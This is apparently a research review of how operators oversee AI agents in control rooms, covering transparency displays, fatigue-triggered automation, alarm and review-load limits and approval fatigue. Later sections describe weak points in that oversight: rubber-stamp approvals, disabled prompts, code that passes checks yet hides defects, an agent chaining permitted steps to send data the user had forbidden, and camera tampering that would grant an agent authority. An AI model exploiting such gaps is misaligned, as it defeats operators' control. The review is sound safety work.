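Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task showed the same shift. But the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the study doesn't show that licensed operators are as susceptible. The pilots' choice of Hanover is better evidence that professionals are susceptible too.

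### Does it help to show the agent's reasoning?

Designers often respond to such results by making the agent more transparent, which seems to help on average. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a large gain in accuracy but also greater dependence on the automation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) also notes that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with advice.

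These findings are compatible. A transparent display can make people better at telling good advice from bad and also lead them to ask for less evidence. Whether it helps on balance depends on which effect is stronger, and that could differ between control rooms.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full plant simulators, testing whether it helps to show operators what the automation is doing. In two of them, the displays showed the activity of individual automatic devices, such as an interlock that prevents a valve from opening, and the crews performed better. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own agent displays, and the benefit didn't appear again. One possible reason is that a symbol can show the simple state of an interlock, while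 a procedure has a history and a next step that the crew has to read and think about. An AI agent is more like the procedure automation.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of the leading model from US military research of what an agent should disclose. Performance improved in some experiments but not in others, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. They also point out that engineers in other fields use "transparent" to mean the opposite, a system that runs so smoothly that the user never notices it. Boeing's developers deliberately made the flight control software on the 737 MAX transparent in this sense, and pilots suffered the consequences when the software received bad data.

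Air traffic controllers haven't been enthusiastic about explanations either. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 expert and student controllers computer-generated solutions to conflicts between aircraft. Each controller saw the bare solution, a heat map of the alternatives the program had tried and a storyboard of the steps, in varying order. For the easier conflicts, they rated the bare solution 4.56 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.67 for the heat map and 3.56 for the storyboard. Their ratings of how well each display conveyed why the program had chosen a solution were almost identical.

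Many of these studies measure whether controllers accept advice, which is a poor guide to whether they would catch a mistake. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* tested two transparent displays on 16 participants and found no significant difference in acceptance. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, varied how much the advice was explained and how closely it matched each controller's own style. A closer match affected how readily controllers accepted the advice and how much they agreed with it. However, an agent that imitates an operator's habits may also repeat the operator's mistakes.

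In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched Project Bluebird's agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account and, for Falcon, also showed the planned routes. In one case, the controllers saw that Hawk was treating an aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing", so they could say exactly what the agent had got wrong. They found Falcon harder to follow because it displayed plans for so many aircraft at once. These findings are preliminary and come from people who were only observing, but they suggest that showing what an agent has taken into account helps, as long as the display doesn't show too much.

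Pilots wanted the same thing. Seventeen of the 32 pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study asked exactly what the tool had included, such as whether the fuel figure allowed for reserves. Only a few asked how the AI worked. Reporting the agent's confidence is probably less useful. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing people the automation's confidence didn't make them use it more accurately. Showing it at 4 a.m. could do harm, because an agent using the wrong limit could still report high confidence.

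*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stories that merely justify a decision from evidence that somebody can test. "Station B has room to take the extra load" is a story, but an operator can test that claim if the agent shows the second line's predicted flow beside its limit. A label on the limit, such as "from the ratings database, last updated in March; tonight's log not checked", would also show where the missing fact is.

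A general warning probably wouldn't be enough. Zhang and colleagues told their pilots beforehand that the tool ignored anything not in its table, and most of the pilots who were given recommendations still forgot about the traffic. A note beside the number might work better, but it would have to appear only when it mattered, or operators would soon stop reading it.

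## Can an agent safely take over work when the operator tires?

An agent can probably take over some routine work from a tired operator, such as sorting alarms or drafting the shift log, without much risk. It is much harder to justify letting the agent change power flows without approval when the operator is tired. The operator is the check on the agent, and this would remove that check on the nights when it is already weakest. Most tests so far have involved simulated people, students or short simulator sessions, so they are weak evidence about a real night shift.

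Engineers call automation adaptive when its share of the work changes during operation. An adaptive system repeats four steps, which might look like this at 4 a.m.:

1. **Estimate the operator's state.** Software combines the roster with a camera's readings and rates the operator as very sleepy.
2. **Decide whether to change the division of work.** The rating is above a threshold that the company set in advance.
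3. **Change it.** The agent takes over small voltage corrections, and the display tells the operator so.
4. **Check the effect.** If the operator is still falling behind ten minutes later, the software calls the shift supervisor.

The system needs one threshold for taking work over and a lower one for giving it back. With a single threshold, it could pass the voltage corrections back and forth all night as the rating hovered around that value. Giving work back is also risky. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey, uses the term "automation shock" for the sudden return of a complex task to somebody who is no longer mentally prepared for it. An operator who got the voltage corrections back during an overload would be in that position.

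People judge their own fatigue poorly, so operators who decide when to hand work over may do it at the wrong time. Software that makes the decision might also choose a bad moment. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a compromise in which the software changes the division of work by default and the operator can override it. This compromise improved performance in simulated robotic arm tasks.

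Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. But a tired operator doesn't always need a lower workload.

### Measuring a tired operator

The software can estimate an operator's state from the roster, the operator's actions, the eyes, or an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

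| Input | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Roster | Night work and short breaks between shifts | A bad day's sleep at home |
| Logged actions | Slow or missing responses | Lapses when there is nothing to do |
| Eye closure | Drifting towards sleep | Inattention with open eyes |
| EEG | Falling alertness, possibly before mistakes appear | Whether the operator has checked the right number |

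The roster is the easiest input to get, because the company has it before the shift starts. Logged actions are also easy, because control systems already record them. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The logged measures included how quickly people switched a valve to manual and how they dealt with alarms. Some of these measures helped predict whether people would respond correctly. The team chose logs partly because operators may find eye trackers and EEG caps too intrusive for daily use.

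An agent makes the logs less useful, however, because the operator takes fewer actions as the agent does more. An operator on the loop might press nothing for an hour, whether alert or asleep.

Eye closure doesn't depend on having work to do. The usual measure is the percentage of time that the eyes are more than 80% closed. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, reviews laboratory studies in which it matched people's missed responses better than blinks or EEG did. Results in more realistic settings are uneven:

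- In ten adults who stayed awake for up to 28 hours, eye closure didn't change during two aviation-related tasks.
- After 29 hours without sleep, it rose in drivers aged 21 to 33 on a closed track, but not in drivers aged 50 to 65.
- Among air traffic controllers, it was higher in the evening and at night in a group of 32, but didn't vary with the time of day in a group of 35 from another unit.

Abe concludes that no single measure is best for real-world use, and that measuring eye closure may miss inattention in people who aren't falling asleep. A camera that tracks eye closure would not flag an operator who stares at the screen and approves everything.

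Other tests also often miss fatigue outside the laboratory. *The Relationships between Human Fatigue and Public Health* describes a multi-day firefighting simulation with 88 volunteers, in which even the most sensitive questionnaire and reaction test often failed to detect fatigue. The commentary recommends using such tests only as one of several layers of defence.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets rules for drowsiness warnings in cars, cites the "relative immaturity" of the technology as a reason for modest requirements. A car must warn its driver at level 8 on a nine-point scale, when the driver is sleepy and making some effort to stay awake, and may also warn at level 7. In March 2026 WP.29 (2026), the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted a proposal based on the European regulation. A warning at level 8 gives a driver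 a chance to pull over, but a control-room operator at that level may already have spent an hour approving an agent's proposals with poor judgement.

False alarms matter as much as misses when a warning transfers work from the operator to the agent. Suppose a camera detects 80% of the five-minute periods in which an operator is dangerously sleepy and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A 12-hour shift has 144 such periods. If the operator is dangerously sleepy in ten of them, the camera flags eight of those and about seven of the other 134, so nearly half of its warnings are false. That would be tolerable if a warning only prompted a colleague to check on the operator, but not if it gave the agent control of the grid.

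Combining several signals may help. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate nuclear operators' situation awareness in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*. Their 41 participants, 33 of them licensed, dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube in a simulator. One part of the system tracks stress through skin conductance and attention through pupil size. Another uses ratings of 11 factors, such as training and task complexity, to predict the operators' scores on a questionnaire, with an average error of 13.8%. But the questionnaire asks operators to rate their own awareness, so an operator who was confident but wrong could score well.

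### FALCON counts cases

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that divides a stream of images between an AI and a human expert. It learns which cases to decide itself and which to send to the expert. Earlier systems of this kind treated the expert's accuracy as constant throughout the day. FALCON also takes into account how many cases the expert has already handled, which lets it estimate fatigue without sensors.

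That count, n, is the system's whole record of the person's state. It starts at zero and changes by a simple rule:

- if the case goes to the person, n rises by 1
- if the case goes to the AI, n stays the same

The person's accuracy, w, depends on n. It climbs during a short warm-up, which ends after a cases, then falls along an S-shaped curve whose midpoint is at m cases:

- warm-up: w = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n/a)²
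- afterwards: w = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here k sets how steep the decline is. In the team's first example curve, accuracy starts at 0.9, peaks at 1 and can fall to 0.7, and k is 0.1. The warm-up takes 5% of the session and the midpoint of the decline comes at 37.5%, so in a session of 100 cases, a = 5 and m = 37.5. After 20 cases, accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3/(1 + e^(−1.75)), or about 0.96.

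| Cases the person has handled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 0.70 |

If the AI is right 80% of the time on average, the person is more accurate than the AI until about the 44th case. Near the midpoint, each extra case lowers the person's accuracy on the next one by about 0.75 percentage points. So it makes sense to send the person only the images that are hard for the AI, even while the person is fresh.

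FALCON learns to do this by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It receives a reward for a correct answer and a penalty if the person's share of the work falls outside set limits. To have the AI decide about 40% of cases, for example, the team kept the person's share between 55% and 65%. The lower limit would be useful in a control room because it stops the system from gradually taking over all the work.

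Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, photographs labelled by emotion, and microscope images of colon tissue and mouse bone. They scored each method by its average accuracy across every possible split of the work between person and AI. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Another test on the everyday photographs suggests that the gain comes from modelling fatigue. When every method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points for a person who barely tired, 3.8 for one who tired normally and 5.0 for one who tired fast.

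But no person took part in any of these tests. Programs stood in for the experts, giving the right answer with probability w and otherwise picking a wrong one at random. One test used a pattern from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but applied it to a simulated expert. The programs were also as likely to err on easy images as on hard ones, whereas real people find some cases harder and may miss the same ones as the AI.

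Two further assumptions make FALCON a poor model of an operator. It assumes that cases the AI handles take no effort from the person, but an operator who is responsible for the agent's actions has to keep watching them. It also measures fatigue only by how many cases the person has handled. On a quiet night, the grid operator could reach 4 a.m. having been awake for 21 hours and handled almost nothing, and FALCON would rate them as nearly fresh. A grid company could replace the count with a sleepiness score based on the roster, but it would then need data on how sleepiness affects real operators' accuracy.

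### NuHF-Claw models the operator's thinking

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for nuclear control rooms that tries to predict where an operator will have trouble, then limits what the agent may do.

The system first matches each step of a written procedure to the screens and buttons the operator will need. ACT-R, a simulation of human attention, memory and movement, then goes through the steps and predicts how long they will take. Because people vary, the system treats the time as a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread of 0.28. If a task typically takes five minutes, an operator who has seven minutes has about an 11% chance of running out of time, and one who has ten minutes has a 0.7% chance.

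A language model separately estimates the chance of a mistake in thinking from conditions such as time pressure and task complexity. The estimate takes up to 150 seconds, which is acceptable for a 15-minute decision but slow for an emergency that changes by the second.

The system combines the two estimates into one risk. When the risk is low, the agent may give minor help with finding the right screen. When it is high, the agent can only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve any action. So the agent has less authority when the operator is likely to err, which is the opposite of taking over. This is safer if the main worry is the agent, but it leaves approval to someone the system has just identified as likely to make a mistake. Sending the request to a second person, if one is available, would fix that.

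Xiao and colleagues tried the system on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. Their model predicted that during a fault, one of the three reactor operators would have a workload of 55.8 out of 100, while the other two would have workloads of 33.3 and 36.7. They report that participants' questionnaires agreed with the model, but they don't give the participants' scores.

The sample was tiny. The paper describes recruiting three graduate students but later mentions six participants. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on the simulator, and the total of about three hours fits six people better than three. The predicted times closely matched the records of the students' cursor movements, which supports the claim that the model can predict how long trained students take to work through a procedure. The test didn't compare their performance with and without the approval rule, and the sessions were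 too short to show what happens late in a night shift.

### Too much work or too little

FALCON gives a tired person less to do, while other researchers have designed systems that give an inattentive person more. Both approaches can be right because fatigue can come from too much work or too little. The review *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* calls these active and passive fatigue. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* accordingly proposes keeping workload between an upper and a lower limit, so that the automation does less when the operator has little to do.

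Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested a system that returned work to operators when their vigilance was low. Fourteen Italian air traffic controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport while an EEG cap and a program calibrated to each controller's brain activity scored their vigilance. In one 45-minute session, the automation did nearly everything throughout. In the other, the program checked the score every five minutes and lowered the level of automation when vigilance was low. Controllers then had to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand, while the screen highlighted aircraft they had neglected and displayed questions about the traffic.

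| Measure | Automation always high | Automation adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in vigilance from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Time in low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 |

The difference in workload could easily be due to chance. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive session, which suggests the change wasn't limited to the EEG.

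The study didn't measure whether the controllers did their job better, because there was nothing to score while the automation was in full control. It also had no session in which the automation changed at random times, so the benefit may have come from the controllers having more to do, whether or not the EEG triggered the changes at the right moments. Calibration is another weakness, because the program learned what low vigilance looks like by comparing the first five minutes of a 15-minute session with the last five. It may partly have learned to recognise how long the session had lasted.

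Designers could get some of the same benefit without a cap. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used much the same simulator tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automatic system monitoring the engines. Participants were poor at noticing the system's failures during the first 40 minutes. Everyone in one group then took over the engine task for ten minutes, while in another group only people whose monitoring had been poor did so. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more failures than people who had never taken over the task.

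The benefit may need more than a few minutes of manual work. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, repeatedly returned the task to students for five minutes at a time. The students caught more malfunctions during those periods but did no better afterwards. With nine students in each condition, the study could have missed a modest lasting effect. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a brief manual spell will keep an operator alert for the rest of the night.

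A grid company could borrow the idea by having the operator work out the state of one part of the grid once an hour from the displays and the log, without the agent. If that part were the area around station B, the operator would find the temporary limit before the overload happened. But the participants in 1996 had stopped paying attention to a machine that seemed to work. A person who has been awake for 21 hours also needs sleep, and extra work does not reduce that need.

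### When is a takeover worth it?

Even a tired operator catches some of the agent's errors, but waiting for that operator's approval can delay good actions. In an invented example, one in 500 of the agent's proposals is wrong, and a tired operator catches 30% of the wrong ones but leaves 1% of the good ones unanswered until it is too late. For every 10,000 proposals, requiring approval then blocks six bad actions and causes about 100 late ones. On these figures, the agent should act alone unless a bad action does more than about 17 times as much harm as a late one.

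This is the best argument for a takeover, and it may well hold for some jobs, such as small voltage corrections, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The risks are different at 4 a.m. The overloaded line can carry its present flow for hours, though the rules call for action within 15 minutes, and the agent's proposal would overload a line that has a damaged fitting. Acting late would break the rules, but the grid might lose a line if the agent carried out its proposal.

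The calculation also shows why a company shouldn't hand work to the agent just because the operator is tired. A tired operator catches a smaller share of errors and gives a larger share of approvals late, but a wrong line limit is no less dangerous. The company should decide in advance which actions are harmless enough for the agent to take alone, then apply the same list whether or not the operator is tired.

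### Moving work without moving authority

The agent can take on much of an operator's workload without gaining any more control over the grid. It can draft log entries, group related alarms or prepare the handover notes, which leaves the operator more attention for decisions. The operator should still do some of these jobs by hand, since writing the log entry about the 400 MW limit helps them remember it.

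When relieving the operator of paperwork isn't enough, a company has several alternatives to giving the agent more authority.

| Response | At 4 a.m. | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a colleague | Another qualified operator checks the redispatch | The colleague may be just as tired |
| Postpone optional work | Planned switching waits for the day shift | The overload still needs attention |
| Move to a safer holding state | Redispatch leaves more spare capacity on busy lines before the small hours | Electricity costs more |
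| Call in relief | A rested operator takes over the desk | The tired operator has to brief the new one |

Alerting a colleague is usually the best first response, because it is quick and a false alarm wastes only a minute or two. The colleague should look at the log and the displays before reading the agent's explanation. Otherwise, a persuasive explanation may mislead both the operator and the colleague.

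A holding state is more useful in some industries than in others. Air traffic controllers can send aircraft into holding patterns, though fuel limits how long they can stay there, and a refinery can often cut the feed to a unit. A power grid can't be paused, so its operators have to build in margin beforehand. Changing state also takes work and can introduce new errors, so an exhausted operator shouldn't have to start the change alone.

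Relief is the only option in the table that replaces the tired person. Under the European rules for testing drowsiness warnings on real roads, a backup has to intervene if a driver becomes too drowsy to control the car safely, and the sleepy driver may not drive again in that test. A control room that followed this rule would need somebody on call every night, which is expensive, and many control rooms are already short of staff.

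When nobody is available to call, the company could allow the agent a small emergency action, such as moving up to 30 MW of generation once from one power station to another, while it keeps trying to reach a person. At 4 a.m. this would reduce the load on the first line from 540 to 520 MW and raise the load on the second from 380 to 392 MW. The first line would still be overloaded, but by less, and the second would stay below its temporary limit even though the agent had the wrong figure. The allowance limits the harm from unforeseen errors, though 30 MW could be too much on another night.

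The software that estimates fatigue should be separate from the agent and unable to change the agent's permissions. If a high fatigue score gave the agent more authority, a dirty camera lens could falsely raise the score and in effect put the agent in charge of the grid. An attacker could also get the agent to act without approval just by tampering with the camera.

### Who sees the fatigue data?

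Monitoring operators for fatigue is a form of surveillance. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* warns of "mental surveillance", and the data can reveal more than sleepiness. In one experiment that Abe reviews, a sedative increased the time people's eyes were closed, so a control-room camera could pick up the effects of an operator's medication.

Managers could use the scores to discipline operators, deny them overtime or choose whom to lay off. Operators who feared this would have good reason to cover the camera or hide how tired they were, and the company would lose the honest reports that fatigue management depends on. The review *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* includes both accuracy and acceptability to users among the things to evaluate in a fatigue detector. But it also notes that many employees can't report their fatigue well without a formal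 assessment tool, even after training. Relying on self-reports alone would therefore protect privacy but make operations somewhat less safe.

The European rules for drowsiness warning systems in cars offer a reasonable model. The system must work without biometric information such as facial recognition. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs, and those data must stay within a closed system. Drivers can manually switch off the warnings but not the monitoring.

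A control room could similarly process the video at the operator's desk and delete it within minutes. The operator would see any warning first, and a colleague would see it if the operator didn't respond. Managers would get only totals for the whole crew, which are more useful for planning. If the system issued warnings on 40% of night shifts, the company would have evidence that the roster was at fault, without needing to know who was on duty.

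Accident investigators would want more than totals. At Texas City they had to infer fatigue from the board operator's schedule, and a record of his eye closures might have shown whether he was fatigued. It could also have made it easier to blame him for a schedule that his managers had allowed. A company that keeps such records should agree with its operators beforehand on who can open them and for what purpose. It should also record what it did about each warning, so that investigators can see whether managers ignored any.

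## How many agent decisions can one person review?

Nobody seems to have measured how many of an AI agent's decisions a control room operator can properly review in an hour. An operator can probably review only a handful of decisions that matter in that time, and fewer when busy with other work. The best starting point is alarm management, because plants already limit how many alarms they expect one person to handle.

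### Limits on alarms

An alarm tells an operator about a problem that needs action. The usual benchmarks come from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines them in one table, which includes these figures for a single operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
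|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

A flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes an operator needs about that long to work out what is wrong, correct it and see the process recover. Operators have to work much faster in an upset. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an analysis of video recordings from simulator training, in which operators took an average of about 49 seconds to respond to each alarm. Research on mental workload suggests people shouldn't be busy for more than 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute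 per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest that this limit is cautious. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) describes hour-long pipeline simulations with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, professional operators spent 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms would take about 13 minutes, more than the ten available. The operators kept up with the more urgent alarms by spending less time on the rest.

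But these operators had no other duties, and Chemical Processing warns that an alarm rate means little without a description of the operator's other work. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says that people can perhaps handle ten simple alarms in ten minutes, but only for short periods.

Many plants miss the targets. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles, mostly in North America. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles met the target for steady running. At 24 of the 37, more than 100 alarms arrived in at least one ten-minute period, a rate at which EEMUA expects operators to give up on the alarm system. The companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably worse.

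Companies can reduce the load on operators by reviewing every alarm and removing those that serve no purpose, a process engineers call rationalisation. A good test comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, whose *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out. Engineers can also add a deadband, a margin that stops an alarm from repeating while a measurement hovers around its limit. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a fixed time.

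The remaining alarms need ranking, and the benchmark split is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Grouping alarms by priority on the screen helped students respond faster at 20 alarms per ten minutes. It helped the professionals less, perhaps because their test had far fewer high-priority alarms.

However, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues concluded from published evidence that reducing the number of alarms had worked less well than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. In their own experiment, how well people detected important alarms depended on how fast alarms appeared, but not on the share that were important, which ranged from 2% to 10%. If the same is true of an agent's requests, spacing them out could help as much as filtering them.

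### Approving a plan takes longer

An operator can acknowledge an alarm by pressing a button, and in a well-run plant somebody has already worked out the response. An agent's proposal, however, is new each time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver has to keep in mind, including the agent's goals, its plan, its past and current actions, and what could go wrong.

To check the 4 a.m. proposal, the operator has to confirm the overload on the first line, find out which other lines would carry more power, compare those flows with the lines' limits and read the log for any information the agent didn't have. That might take four minutes.

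A company can estimate how many such reviews fit into an hour. If other duties take D minutes of each hour, one review takes m minutes, and the operator should be busy for at most 80% of the time (48 minutes), then:

- reviews per hour = (48 − D) / m

Suppose phone calls, switching and monitoring take 28 minutes of each hour, which leaves 20 minutes for reviews.

| Minutes per review | Reviews per hour |
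|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |

The Texas City board operator's estimated workload came to 52.5 minutes an hour, so by this formula he had no time to review anything.

An hourly average also doesn't show how long each request waits. In the simplest queueing model, tasks arrive at random and take two minutes on average. A request then waits an average of two minutes if the operator is busy half the time, eight minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. The grid operator has 15 minutes to relieve the overloaded line, so an 18-minute wait would be too long. Urgent requests can go first, but then the others wait even longer. Prompt answers therefore depend on leaving the operator some idle time, such as the fifth of the shift in the 80% case.

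### A reviewer with a capacity

These calculations assume that the operator reviews the last request of the night as well as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets those below a threshold run and escalates the others, meaning that it refers them to a person. This person catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, n, reaches a capacity, C. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

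- reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

For a capacity of 25:

| Request | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 1.0 |
| 45th | 1 − 0.02 × 20 | 0.6 |
| 65th | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 0.2 |

From the 65th request onwards, the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

If the company sets the escalation threshold too high, dangerous actions run without review, and if it sets the threshold too low, harmless requests tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the software escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the software escalated everything.

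Even the best policy for a capacity of 25 sent the reviewer 80 requests, well past the point where reliability is lowest. It sent that many because the software was also bad at judging these actions, which Turan chose because they were hard to judge.

These percentages are weak evidence about a real control room. Turan simulated the reviewer and assumed the decline, and acknowledges that the main result, that too much escalation makes the system less safe, follows directly from that assumption. The actions came from coding, such as deleting files or deploying software. A single person labelled them and rated about two-thirds as dangerous, which is probably a far higher share than an operator would see.

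The model also leaves out time. Like FALCON, it counts cases, so in the model 65 requests in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 65 in a week, and a break makes no difference. A control room shouldn't adopt 25 as its limit. The model's useful idea is that harmless requests also tire the operator, who may look less carefully at a redispatch after approving fifty small voltage corrections.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests turning this idea into a rule. An organisation would set a maximum review load for each person and level of risk. When requests exceeded it, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing down is fine for planned switching but not for an overload with a 15-minute deadline, so a control room would have to keep some of the operator's capacity free for urgent requests.

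### What reviewers do in practice

Most evidence about how people review agents' work comes from software development, where agents are already common. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people decided whether to accept code written by agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell.

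In Yu and colleagues' study, approval rose with experience. One plausible reason is approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully because they have had so many requests, but the agents may also have improved. Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as evidence that reviewers were making less effort. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the study had no measure of code quality.

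Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the actions had gone through automatically. Some users had turned off the approval prompts to avoid facing hundreds in a session. Others saw prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

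People who do review can look for the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

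In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the defect. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, but running the supplied example again would not. Similarly, at 4 a.m., rerunning the contingency analysis with the outdated limit would not reveal that the limit was wrong, but reading the log could.

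Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was spent on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer a good check takes. Still, it suggests that an operator with only a few minutes per request will miss errors they would find with more time.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

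### Approving consequences instead of steps

A better display can help people catch more errors, but it can also take more of their time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless until somebody connects them with earlier steps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives no reason to refuse.

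Eighty people made 960 decisions with one of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
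| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the log and the consequence display could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people wrongly approved seven of 30 requests with each.

The better displays also reduce how many requests a person can handle. In 20 minutes, a person could review about 73 requests with the short description, but only about 36 with the consequence display. A control room could recover some of that time by asking the operator to approve a whole redispatch at once, with its effect on every affected line shown, instead of approving the changes at power stations A and B separately.

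People can review an agent's work faster without reviewing it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work with 12 people. The participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. If a company used the time saved to send reviewers more requests, more errors would probably get through.

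Supervising several agents at once raises the same problem. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, who most commonly ran three coding sessions at a time. They then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and tested it on 16 developers. With it, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

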